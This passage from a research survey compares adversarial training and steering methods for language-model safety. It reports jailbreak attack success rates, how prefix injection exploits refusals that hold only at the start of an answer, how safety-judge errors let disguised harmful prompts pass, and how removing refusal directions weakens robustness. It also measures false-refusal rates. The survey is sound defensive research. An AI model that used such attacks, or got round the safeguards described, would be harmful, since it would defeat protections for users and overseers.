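With f = h and d = 0.2, a harmful answer beats a refusal once m is above 0.60, and the safe answer's lead over the harmful one shrinks from 2h to 2dh. The two errors may well occur together because WildGuard judges both the prompt and the answer, and a fictional frame that makes a request look innocent may also make the reply look innocent.

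Raising f also increases the attacker's reward for fooling the judge. If the defender refuses, the attacker scores −(h + f) when the judge labels the prompt harmful and −(h − f) when it doesn't, so fooling the judge is worth 2f. The attacker's score for keeping the seed's label counters this by adding v for a match and subtracting v for a mismatch, but fooling the judge still gives a net gain whenever f is larger than v. A developer who raises f to reduce false refusals without raising v makes mislabelled prompts more likely.

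Under some conditions, attackers produce more rewrites that don't match the seed's label. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the faithfulness of its rewrites fell to about 60%. This figure is not an estimate of m, because it includes harmless seeds and does not separate the judge's mistakes from rewrites that actually changed the request.

MAGIC avoids the error by taking the label from the seed. This sets m to zero, so a harmful answer always scores 2h + 2f less than a refusal, and raising f widens the gap. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a similar idea without an attacker-defender game. It collects cases in which a model refuses a plain harmful request but answers a jailbroken version, and treats the refusal as the correct response to both. Both approaches assume that the rewritten request still asks for the same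 thing as the original.

### Shallow protection

A model may reliably refuse at the start of an answer without learning what to do if it begins to comply. Prefix injection exploits this by dictating the answer's opening words. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) argues that the usual form of adversarial training leaves this weakness because it teaches the model to produce a fixed refusal after each attack.

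Their argument uses the recovery probability, r(w), which is the chance that a model will refuse after it has written the opening w. Suppose that w is a compliant opening, that neither w nor any continuation of it appears in the training text, and that the model's next-word probabilities after different openings can vary independently. The proposition is that two models can then have the same training loss even though one always recovers from w and the other never does. The loss depends only on word probabilities along the stored refusals, and the two models differ only after w.

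Ordinary testing may not tell these models apart either. If ρ is the chance that a model writes w, then

chance of refusing = chance of refusing without writing w + ρ · r(w)

so the two models' refusal rates differ by exactly ρ. If ρ is 1%, one model might refuse 99% of the time and the other 100%.

Helpfulness pressure could raise ρ by making agreeable openings more common. Suppose ρ rises from 1% to 30% on some attack, and every failure to recover produces a harmful answer. A model that never recovers would then comply 30% of the time, and one that recovers nine times out of ten would comply 3% of the time. This could happen without any change in the model's ability to recognise harm.

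A second proposition covers training that also penalises a stored harmful answer. Such training makes the next word of that answer less likely but does not determine what the model does after a different word, so the model can still give a harmful answer in other wording. Both propositions describe what the loss allows, which may differ from what a real network learns. A real network uses the same parameters to produce the words after every opening, so training on refusals may improve recovery anyway.

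Adversarial Self-Distillation tries to train recovery directly. A student model sees the jailbreak and writes an answer. A teacher, which is a frozen copy of the same model, sees the plain harmful request and assigns probabilities to each next word in the student's answer. If the answer is harmful, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position, including positions after it has begun to comply. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that, for any opening w,

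|student's recovery probability − teacher's recovery probability| ≤ √(D/2)

where D measures how much their possible continuations differ after w. With D = 0.02, the two can differ by at most 0.10. This helps only if the teacher recovers well, and the loss used in practice is an approximation of D.

Training used 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, and testing used 100 others from JailbreakBench, a similar collection. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts worked. In the original Qwen2.5-14B, every test behaviour could be elicited by at least one of five attack methods. The share was 44% after Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), an earlier method that trains on fixed refusals, and 14% after Adversarial Self-Distillation. On Llama 3 8B, the corresponding figures were 100%, 47% and 8%.

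DAT and Adversarial Self-Distillation also greatly increased false refusals. Qwen's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 84.0% to 50.0% with DAT and 31.2% with Adversarial Self-Distillation. Llama's fell from 80.0% to 42.4% and 44.0%, respectively. Improving the training signal for attacks can evidently leave much of the helpfulness problem unsolved.

Evidence for the proposed mechanism is mixed. When the researchers sampled 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests from the DAT version of Qwen, they got only 268 distinct texts, one of which made up 99.7% of the answers. This is consistent with the model having learned one stock refusal. The researchers also forced models to continue from the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant answer. After eight of these tokens, the DAT version of Qwen gave no direct refusals, while the model trained by Adversarial Self-Distillation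 still refused a substantial share of the time.

But the DAT model usually looped or stopped abruptly instead of giving harmful answers. On Llama, both models complied 9% of the time after eight tokens, and DAT refused directly more often (16% versus 6%). A model can therefore fail to return to refusing without giving a harmful answer, and better robustness to complete attacks did not consistently come with better recovery.

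The same paper contains a direct test of adding helpfulness pressure. Its "benign anchor" makes the model imitate its frozen copy on harmless prompts. The researchers trained Llama for one round with and without the anchor, using either self-distillation or ordinary imitation of the teacher's answers:

| Training | Behaviours elicited by at least one attack | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
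| None | 100% | 80.0% |
| Self-distillation with anchor | 98% | 75.6% |
| Self-distillation without anchor | 1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary imitation with anchor | 51% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary imitation without anchor | 4% | 1.2% |

Within each method, the anchor restored helpfulness and made attacks much more successful. A moving threshold would produce this result, but it isn't evidence that helpfulness pressure undoes robustness a model has already learned, because the anchor was present from the start and the self-distilled model had changed little from the original after one round. The version that reached 8% after seven rounds also used an anchor, although with a lower learning rate, a different mix of harmless prompts and an explicit instruction for the teacher to refuse. The anchor may therefore have slowed the learning of robustness rather than prevented it. Each row also comes from a single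 training run.

### Hard harmless examples could reduce both errors

Helpfulness pressure could also improve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The arguments above all depend on that ability staying fixed or on training not reaching the relevant part of the model's behaviour. In the threshold example, the disguised request got through because the model rated it 0.20 and the threshold rose to 0.25. If the new training also taught the model to see past the disguise and rate the request 0.60, the model would refuse it more firmly than before. It might also learn to rate a harmless role play 0.05 and answer it.

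Whether this happens probably depends on whether the model could mistake the harmless prompts for attacks. For Qwen, *Adversarial Self-Distillation* used an anchor of ordinary chat prompts, which the model couldn't mistake for attacks. The trained model kept almost all of its multiple-choice accuracy, but its refusal rate on XSTest questions that use a dangerous-sounding word in a harmless sense rose from 8% to 68%. In one case it called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands to do it.

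If a harmless prompt has the same tone and format as a jailbreak, the model can't use either to tell them apart. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses WildJailbreak's harmless prompts to teach the model to distinguish an attack-like style from a harmful request. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) similarly uses FakeHarm, a set of 18 types of harmless prompt that use alarming words or topics, including figures of speech, satire and historical discussion. A filter removes prompts that WildGuard classifies as harmful.

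The clearest result comes from a harm detector that triggers a separate defence, not from a model's own refusals. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the detector initially fired on 78% of harmless prompts inside a jailbreak wrapper. After the researchers added such prompts to its training as examples of what not to flag, it fired on none. The defence built on the detector kept attack success to 3.3%. A detector can therefore learn to ignore a wrapper and still detect the harm inside it, at least for wrappers like those it was trained on. Training a whole model to act on the difference between a wrapper and its contents is harder.

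Collecting the right examples is also hard. *Self-Mined Hardness* samples four answers to each harmless prompt and keeps the prompt only if at least one answer isn't a refusal. This discards the prompts that the model refuses all four times, which are the mistakes most in need of correction. Its 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, so if refusals were spread evenly across prompts, about one prompt in a thousand would be discarded. The actual figure was 9%, because the refusals were concentrated on particular prompts.

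### What each account predicts

These accounts can be tested against one another because they disagree about which attacks should return and what should stop them:

| Account | Attack success as helpfulness pressure rises | Distinguishing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving threshold | Rises, especially for disguised requests that the model was only just refusing | Discriminability stays the same |
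| Mislabelled prompts | Rises for disguises that the training judge mistakes for harmless prompts | The rise disappears with correct seed labels |
| Shallow protection | Rises most for attacks that produce a compliant opening | Training the model to recover reduces the rise |
| Better discrimination | Falls, or stays level while false refusals fall | Discriminability rises, including on unfamiliar attacks |

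False refusals should fall in all four cases, so an improvement in benign compliance can't show which account is right. A rise in attack success can't settle the question either, because training can improve discrimination and move the threshold at once. Suppose the model that refused 95% of attacks and 30% of harmless lookalikes is trained further, raising its discriminability from 2.17 to 2.50 and cutting its false refusals to 10%. Attack success would still rise from 5% to 11%. The model would be better at telling requests apart but easier to jailbreak. In principle, a developer could bring attack success back down to 5% by making the model slightly readier to refuse, while keeping false refusals below 30%.

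## Does robustness fall when helpfulness is restored during attacker-defender training?

In Self-RedTeam, robustness usually falls when helpfulness is restored, although most of it remains. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B in several ways, including self-play, in which one model is both attacker and defender. They ran self-play with and without the conversational loss, an optional term that trains the model to imitate ordinary conversation. Comparing these two versions is the closest thing to a direct test, because the loss is the only intended difference between them. The "fixed prompts" versions in the table had no attacker.

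| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Self-play with conversational loss | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 38.1% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
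| Fixed prompts with conversational loss | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 37.7% |

Self-play made the model much harder to jailbreak but cost it almost half of its AlpacaEval score. The conversational loss restored the whole score, and attack success rose by 10.0 points on WildJailbreak and 6.6 on DAN. To see how much of the robustness gain this gave back, divide the rise by the original gain:

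share given back = (success with the loss − success without it) / (original success − success without it)

The model lost 21% of its gain on WildJailbreak [(37.2 − 27.2) / (74.2 − 27.2)] and 37% of its gain on DAN [(10.6 − 4.0) / (21.7 − 4.0)].

The loss barely changed how often the model answered harmless prompts. The model complied with three or four more of WildJailbreak's 250 harmless prompts and two fewer on XSTest. Self-play had left little false refusal to fix at this size, so the loss instead restored some of the quality of the answers. Quality recovered only partly on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 80.4% to 69.1% with self-play and rose to 74.3% with the loss.

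### The same comparison on other models

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more models. The share of the robustness gain given back was:

| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest jailbreaks | HarmBench ready-made attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 52% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 49% | 44% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21% | 37% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | −2% | 29% | 23% |
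| Llama 3.1 8B with refusal removed | −65% | −35% | −11% | 3% |

A negative share means that attack success fell when the loss was added. DAN, the test set closest to pure competing-objective attacks, had the largest share on all three Qwen models. We would expect this if helpfulness pressure were especially good at reviving this kind of jailbreak. But the pattern did not hold on ordinary Llama, where attack success on DAN hardly changed (24.6% without the loss, 23.9% with it).

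The loss unexpectedly made the Llama model with refusal removed more cautious. The model's WildJailbreak attack success fell from 53.6% to 24.0%, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts it answered also fell, from 91.8% to 80.6%. The "helpfulness" data may explain this. A diagram of how the researchers built the data shows ordinary Llama 3.1 8B writing the stored answers and the reasoning behind them. If they reused that data here, the refusal-free model was learning to imitate a safer one. This is a guess, because their text says only that the initial model wrote the answers. Whatever the cause, this case tells us little about helpfulness pressure, since the model became less willing to answer.

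The rises on the other models may be due to chance. The best guide to how much such training varies between runs is AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with three different random seeds. WildJailbreak attack success had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across those runs. If Self-RedTeam varies as much, two single runs of an identical recipe would typically differ by around 7 or 8 points, so a 10-point gap on the 14B model would not be remarkable on its own.

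The consistency of the results is more persuasive, since attack success rose in 15 of 16 comparisons across the four ordinary models and four test sets. These comparisons are not independent, because each model contributes four. Still, attack success against the 7B model on WildJailbreak rose 17.1 points, from 31.8% to 48.9%, and the second figure is an average of three runs. The same paper's comparison of Self-RedTeam with other defences shows a similar rise for that model (33.4% to 48.4%) and a smaller one for Llama (14.4% to 19.2%).

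### The threshold moved more than the ability to discriminate

WildJailbreak has both harmful jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes, so its scores allow a rough check on why attack success rose. The calculation below uses the discriminability and criterion formulas from Gupta and Tanwisuth's work on system prompts. It counts every safe response to an attack as a refusal, which is an approximation because a model can also respond safely without refusing. Higher discriminability means the model better separates attacks from lookalikes, and a higher criterion means it is less inclined to refuse either.

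| Model | Discriminability: original | Self-play | Self-play with loss | Criterion: original | Self-play | Self-play with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.31 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 1.75 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.76 | 2.30 | 2.19 | 1.53 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 2.13 | 2.31 | 1.30 | −0.02 | 0.36 |

Self-play improved every model's discriminability and made every model more willing to refuse. Adding the conversational loss left discriminability roughly intact but undid part of the increase in willingness to refuse. A moving threshold predicts this pattern, which makes the lost robustness look less serious than the raw attack success rates suggest. For example, the 7B model trained with self-play alone refused 6.0% of the harmless prompts, while the version with the conversational loss refused 2.1%.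 If the second version were made cautious enough to refuse 6.0% as well, the same bell curves imply that about 31% of attacks would succeed, almost exactly the rate for self-play alone.

The loss could shift a threshold because all of its examples show the model answering, and half of them use WildJailbreak's harmless seeds, which are phrased like harmful requests.

These estimates are fragile, however, because a false refusal rate of 2.1% is about five prompts out of 250. Three more refusals would lower the estimated discriminability by about 0.2. The estimates also don't cover DAN, which has no harmless counterpart in these experiments. A model could keep its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless WildJailbreak prompts while losing some of its resistance to personas.

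### Did the loss weaken the defender or the attacker?

The fixed-prompt pair complicates this explanation. In that pair, too, the conversational loss raised the 14B model's AlpacaEval score by 13 points, but attack success did not rise on WildJailbreak or DAN. When Liu and colleagues added the loss to fixed-prompt training, attack success on WildJailbreak fell on all five models. The falls were small on Qwen (for example, from 59.4% to 56.6% at 7B) and larger on ordinary Llama (34.5% to 25.9%). If the loss simply made every defender more willing to answer jailbreak-like prompts, we would expect it to raise attack success here as well.

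Robustness fell on DAN for the smaller Qwen models, with attack success rising from 18.6% to 32.8% at 3B and from 12.4% to 21.4% at 7B. The success rate of WildGuardTest's jailbreaks also rose by 2.8 to 4.7 points on all three Qwen models. The fixed-prompt results are therefore mixed, and the flat result at 14B does not hold on every test.

Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for the attacker and the defender, so in self-play the conversational loss trains both, pulling them towards the original model. A model trained in every update partly to imitate polite answers to harmless questions might write weaker attacks, leaving the defender less to learn from. The pair trained on fixed prompts differs because it has no attacker to weaken. The rise in attack success in self-play could therefore come partly from poorer adversarial training rather than from greater willingness to help.

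There is some evidence against this. For Llama, Liu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the trained attackers' prompts under the original model with refusal removed. Higher perplexity means the prompts were less predictable to that model. Adding the loss raised perplexity from 20.0 to 24.7 and barely changed the prompts' diversity, so the attacker had evidently not returned to its original behavior. But less predictable prompts are not necessarily more effective, and the paper does not test attackers trained with and without the loss against the same defender, which would settle the question.

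Slower learning could also explain the gap. Both self-play versions stopped after 200 steps, and one of them trained on the conversational loss as well as the game at each step. A longer run might have closed the gap, or widened it by giving the imitation data more time to pull the model back.

Judge errors seem less likely to explain most of the increase. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with the loss but replaced WildGuard with the newer Qwen3Guard, WildJailbreak attack success fell from 48.9% to 44.1%, still far above the 31.8% for self-play without the loss. Compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts stayed at about 98%. The test is incomplete because the new judge still labelled the rewritten prompts instead of using the seeds' labels.

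### Keeping chat quality without the conversational loss

Self-play without hidden reasoning largely avoided the damage that the conversational loss repaired. In the hidden-reasoning versions, the model had to write private reasoning in a set format before its public answer. Without that format or the conversational loss, self-play on the 14B model scored 37.7% on AlpacaEval and 79.9% on IFEval, both close to the original model's scores. WildJailbreak attack success was 30.8%, lower than the 37.2% for hidden reasoning with the conversational loss, but the model wrongly refused about five more of the 250 harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

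The 7B model behaved similarly. Without hidden reasoning, it scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval and had a WildJailbreak attack success rate of 37.3%, compared with 34.9% and 48.9% with both hidden reasoning and the loss. So for Qwen, much of the apparent conflict between good conversation and robustness seems to come from the reasoning format. Wen and colleagues report that in MAGIC, requiring the defender to write its reasoning in this format also damaged its general abilities, so they required it only of the attacker.

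The Llama results show why this is not a general solution. Without hidden reasoning, attack success on WildJailbreak fell to 2.4%, but the model refused nearly half of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, even though it answered 98.5% of XSTest's safe prompts. Its discriminability was about the same as with hidden reasoning (2.05 versus 2.13), but its criterion was much lower (−0.95 versus −0.02), so almost all of the extra robustness came from refusing more. For Llama, adding hidden reasoning was a form of helpfulness pressure, and it raised attack success on WildJailbreak to 14.0%. Adding the conversational loss raised it further, to 21.4%, and increased compliance with the harmless prompts from 85.2% to 93.6%.

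### MAGIC: a stronger attacker and a less cautious defender

MAGIC's full method is also less robust but more helpful than its simpler versions, this time without imitation training. Wen and colleagues compared it with a version whose attacker was frozen after its initial lessons, and with MAGIC-base, whose attacker was an ordinary model with no lessons in attack strategies and no written reasoning. The last two columns below show the same rough calculation for the WildJailbreak scores.

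| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% | 2.52 | 0.12 |
| MAGIC-base | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% | 2.56 | −0.13 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% | 2.70 | 0.50 |

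The full method answered 23 more of the 250 harmless lookalikes than MAGIC-base and let through two and a half times as many attacks. Stronger helpfulness pressure from the reward doesn't explain the difference, because MAGIC-base received no less of it. The two methods were meant to differ in their attackers, and MAGIC-base's weaker attacker would normally be expected to leave its defender less robust than the full method's.

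A likely explanation is that MAGIC's attacker also disguises harmless requests. Wen and colleagues trained it on 8,800 rewritten harmful prompts and 20,000 harmless ones that another model had rewritten to look adversarial, which would make it better at disguising both kinds. Against MAGIC-base's attacker, which did not get this training, a defender could do well by treating anything that looked like a jailbreak as one. Against the full method's attacker, a defender following that rule would lose points on harmless prompts, so it would have to become less likely to treat the style as a sign of harm.

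This would apply helpfulness pressure through the training prompts, with the reward formula unchanged. Discriminability rose slightly, from 2.56 to 2.70, which is about what a handful of harmless prompts could produce by chance. The criterion changed much more, so the stronger attacker mostly moved the defender to a more useful threshold. Both versions separated harmful from harmless prompts much better than the original model did.

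On other models, gains in robustness did not always reduce helpfulness. On Llama 3.1 8B, MAGIC cut WildJailbreak attack success from 65.9% to 14.7% and DAN from 51.7% to 5.0%, while AlpacaEval stayed at about 24% and XSTest compliance rose from 90.8% to 93.2%. Qwen2.5-14B ended up even harder to jailbreak but became less helpful. WildJailbreak attack success fell from 58.3% to 7.6% and DAN from 17.3% to 0.3%, but XSTest compliance fell from 93.6% to 88.8% and AlpacaEval from 38.1% to 31.0%. Trying to restore helpfulness would be more informative on the 14B model, because training made that model less helpful.

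### AdvGRPO: a stronger attacker and a more cautious defender

In AdvGRPO, strengthening the attacker had the opposite effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender against a 7B attacker and a 14B attacker in separate runs. The defender trained against the larger attacker had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak (21.2% versus 31.7%), but it also complied with fewer of the harmless lookalikes (88.8% versus 95.6%, or 17 fewer prompts). Compliance on XSTest fell less, from 95.6% to 93.6%.

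Discriminability on WildJailbreak was 1.33 before training, 2.18 after training with the smaller attacker, and 2.02 with the larger one. The criterion fell from 0.61 with the smaller attacker to 0.21 with the larger one. So the stronger attacker again changed the defender's caution more than its ability to tell the prompts apart, but it made this defender warier. This reversal could be because the two systems treat harmless requests differently. AdvGRPO never disguises its harmless requests, so better disguises only give the defender more reason to distrust anything that looks disguised. This is still a hypothesis because there was only one run per attacker, but it would be easy to test by letting the larger attacker rewrite harmless requests as well.

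The three-seed ablation asks a different question, namely which parts of AdvGRPO's recipe matter for safety:

| Version of AdvGRPO | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 95.6% ± 1.8 |
| Rewards combined before normalisation | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 | 96.8% ± 2.1 |
| Attacker and defender alternate every step | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 | 96.3% ± 1.0 |
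| Attacker starts untrained | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 | 96.9% ± 1.0 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations in percentage points. Average attack success on WildJailbreak varied by about ten points between versions, while XSTest compliance varied by little more than one point. Helpfulness scores on held-out harmless requests stayed high in every run. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that these components affect safety but not utility.

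A developer might be able to make a defender safer without making it less helpful by improving the attacks it trains on. In the ablation where the attacker started untrained, the defender dominated early on, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, and it ended up less robust on average. But the ablation does not report compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which fell when the attacker was larger. XSTest's questions are plain, so they could easily miss a defender becoming more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

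The defender remained vulnerable to DAN attacks even with the full recipe. These attacks succeeded 24.0% to 25.7% of the time across the two main runs, down from 39.3%, while HarmBench attack success fell from 18.8% to 4.7% with the larger attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker had become too repetitive. It came to favour a few framings, such as a thriller or crime novel, so the defender had little practice against other styles. This is a simpler explanation for DAN's persistence here than helpfulness pressure.

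### AdvGame: large gains with uneven compliance

AdvGame shows how much safety a system can gain while still rewarding compliance, and how misleading a single measure of helpfulness can be. Paulus and colleagues report these results for their main version, which trains on pairwise preferences:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B: before | After | Llama 3.1 8B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attack success | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
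| DAN attack success | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| HarmBench attack success | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 29.9% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 32.8% |

The Qwen results are good on nearly every measure. Attack success fell by more than two thirds on each test set, and the model still answered 94.4% of the harmless lookalikes. Llama improved almost as much on WildJailbreak but refused about 30% of the harmless prompts. It also became more compliant on XSTest, and its AlpacaEval score rose. A developer who looked only at XSTest and AlpacaEval would conclude that AdvGame had made Llama safer and more helpful.

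By the same rough calculation, Llama got no better at telling harmful WildJailbreak prompts from harmless ones. Its discriminability was 2.04 both before and after training, while its criterion fell from 1.24 to −0.50. The whole reduction in WildJailbreak attack success could therefore come from refusing more prompts of that kind, harmful or not. That would also fit the DAN result, where attack success fell by only 7.3 points. Learning to refuse prompts in WildJailbreak's style might barely help against DAN's personas, but learning to recognize harmful intent should have helped more.

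Restoring helpfulness would be most likely to bring jailbreaks back on Llama. If Llama had to answer 98.8% of the harmless lookalikes again and its discriminability stayed at 2.04, attack success would return to its starting level. To avoid that, the extra training would have to teach Llama to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones better. Qwen is in a better position because its discriminability after training was about 2.96. Its discriminability before training can't be usefully calculated because the original model refused none of the harmless prompts.

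Changes to AdvGame's training method also altered safety without a matching change in conversation quality. When the attacker was trained only to follow the required format, WildJailbreak attack success was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% for the main version. Scores on Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares answers to difficult user requests, were almost identical (61.8% and 61.3%). WildJailbreak attack success rose to 49.5% when Paulus and colleagues generated the training answers with the defender's current weights instead of the usual running average of its recent weights. The Arena-Hard score hardly changed (60.6%).

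Replacing pairwise comparisons with individual scores raised WildJailbreak attack success to 30.8% and lowered Arena-Hard to 56.3%. Paulus and colleagues think individual scores are easier for a model to exploit. Models with nearly the same conversational ability can differ several-fold in how often jailbreaks succeed, because of choices unrelated to how strongly training rewards helpfulness. These results don't fit a simple trade-off in which each gain in helpfulness reduces robustness.

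### No ablation varies helpfulness pressure alone

None of the ablations described here changes only the weight on helpfulness or only the share of harmless prompts, which would be the most useful comparison. Liu and colleagues switched the conversational loss on or off and kept its weight the same when they moved between Llama and Qwen. Wen and colleagues list a single pair of reward weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave safety and helpfulness equal weight and used harmless prompts for half of each defender batch. AdvGame's preferences have no such weight, although its mix of harmful and harmless seeds could serve the same purpose.

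An on-off comparison doesn't show how attack success depends on the amount of pressure to be helpful. Halving the weight on Self-RedTeam's conversational loss might have restored most of the AlpacaEval score while erasing much less than 21% of the WildJailbreak gain, or robustness might have dropped at even the smallest weight. Testing this in self-play would require varying the weight and applying the loss only to the defender, so that the attacker stayed equally strong at every setting.

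## Does steering a model away from false refusals make it easier to jailbreak?

In experiments so far, steering a model away from false refusals usually makes it easier to jailbreak. Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by altering its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It needs no retraining, so it can reduce false refusals with little compute. It also allows a clean comparison, because the steered and unsteered models have the same weights and differ only in the steering.

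### How steering works

To find a direction, researchers run the model on two sets of examples, such as answered and refused requests, and record the activations at a chosen layer. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(activations for answered requests) − mean(activations for refused requests)

They can then replace each activation a with a + αv, where α sets the steering strength. Alternatively, they can find a direction v that represents refusal and remove it, which is called ablation, by replacing a with a − (v·a)v. Here v has length one, and v·a measures how far a extends along v.

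Adding a vector pushes every prompt by the same amount. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, suggest thinking of refusal as a gate that compares a score with a threshold. Suppose the model refuses whenever g·a > t, where g is the direction the gate depends on. After steering, it refuses whenever

g·a > t − α(g·v)

If v points away from refusal, g·v is negative, so the threshold rises equally for harmful and harmless requests. This is the moving threshold described earlier, with activations in place of estimated harm. In a real network, the rise may not be equal, because later layers can respond to the same push differently for different prompts.

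Ablation can be more selective, since it removes more from activations that extend further along v, but only if v is the right direction. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed a false-refusal direction f by comparing harmless requests that sound harmful with ordinary harmless ones. When they ablated f from Llama 2 7B, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 2.3% to 46.1%, so f evidently included much of what makes the model refuse them.

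They therefore computed a true-refusal direction r from harmful requests, scaled it to length one, and subtracted the overlap:

f′ = f − λ(r·f)r

When λ = 1, f′ is perpendicular to r, so ablating f′ leaves the true-refusal component intact. Smaller values of λ remove only part of the overlap, which is why the method is called partial orthogonalization. With the corrected direction, compliance with OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts rose from 14.8% to 65.6%, while compliance with harmful requests was only 3.1%. The harmful requests were plain ones with no jailbreaks, so this test doesn't show whether the model became easier to jailbreak.

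### Plain requests hide most of the damage

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, added the jailbreaks. They steered four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples and five methods:

- difference in means, the subtraction described above;
- a linear probe, which trains a classifier to separate the two sets of activations and uses its weights as the direction;
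- a supervised steering vector, adjusted directly to make the desired answers more probable;
- ReFT-r1, which combines the last two objectives and adds a penalty that keeps the intervention sparse;
- partial orthogonalization.

The first four add a vector, and the last ablates one. For the first four, Goyal and Daumé III tried to protect true refusals by including harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples of desired behaviour. They chose the settings that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless lookalikes and compliance with plain harmful requests, without considering jailbreaks.

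The jailbreak test used 2,500 prompts, made by putting each of 25 jailbreak prefixes in front of each of 100 harmful queries. The prefixes came from the same collection as the DAN prompts. The safety score is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. PHTest, the main test of false refusal, consists of harmless queries that resemble harmful ones.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe raised PHTest compliance by 0.10, to 0.94, but lowered safety under jailbreaks by 0.30, to 0.25. Partial orthogonalization raised compliance by 0.09 and lowered safety by only 0.03 on plain harmful queries, but by 0.25 under jailbreaks. The ranges below cover all five methods.

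| Model | Gain in PHTest compliance | Safety on plain harmful queries: unsteered | Change | Safety under jailbreaks: unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
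| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score at least doubled, from 0.08 to between 0.16 and 0.23, though its safety losses look small. On every model, a method with the largest gain on PHTest also had the largest loss under jailbreaks, counting ties.

The score fell further on jailbroken queries than on plain ones partly because it started lower. With the linear probe, the score on plain queries dropped from 0.97 to 0.87, which is about 0.75 standard deviations on the bell curve used earlier to separate threshold from discriminability. The same shift would lower the score on jailbroken queries from 0.55 to 0.27, and it actually fell to 0.25. So the linear probe may have weakened both kinds of refusal equally.

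Partial orthogonalization doesn't fit this explanation. Its safety score on plain queries fell from 0.97 to 0.94, which would predict a fall from 0.55 to about 0.42 under jailbreaks, but the score under jailbreaks fell to 0.30. On Qwen, it raised safety on plain queries from 0.88 to 0.93 but lowered it under jailbreaks from 0.60 to 0.48, and no single threshold shift produces both changes. The method protected the kind of refusal in its training examples but weakened another kind.

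The refusals that Goyal and Daumé III added to the training examples also did little to reduce the jailbreak losses of difference in means, the simplest method. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lost 0.28 with or without them. The loss barely changed on Qwen and Gemma, and on Llama 3.2 3B it was larger with the added refusals (0.15 versus 0.09). The supervised steering vector did lose less with them on Llama 3.1 8B (0.19 instead of 0.32), but its gain on PHTest also shrank from 0.10 to 0.04, and its compliance on OR-Bench fell below the unsteered level.

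### Do jailbroken prompts resemble harmless ones inside the model?

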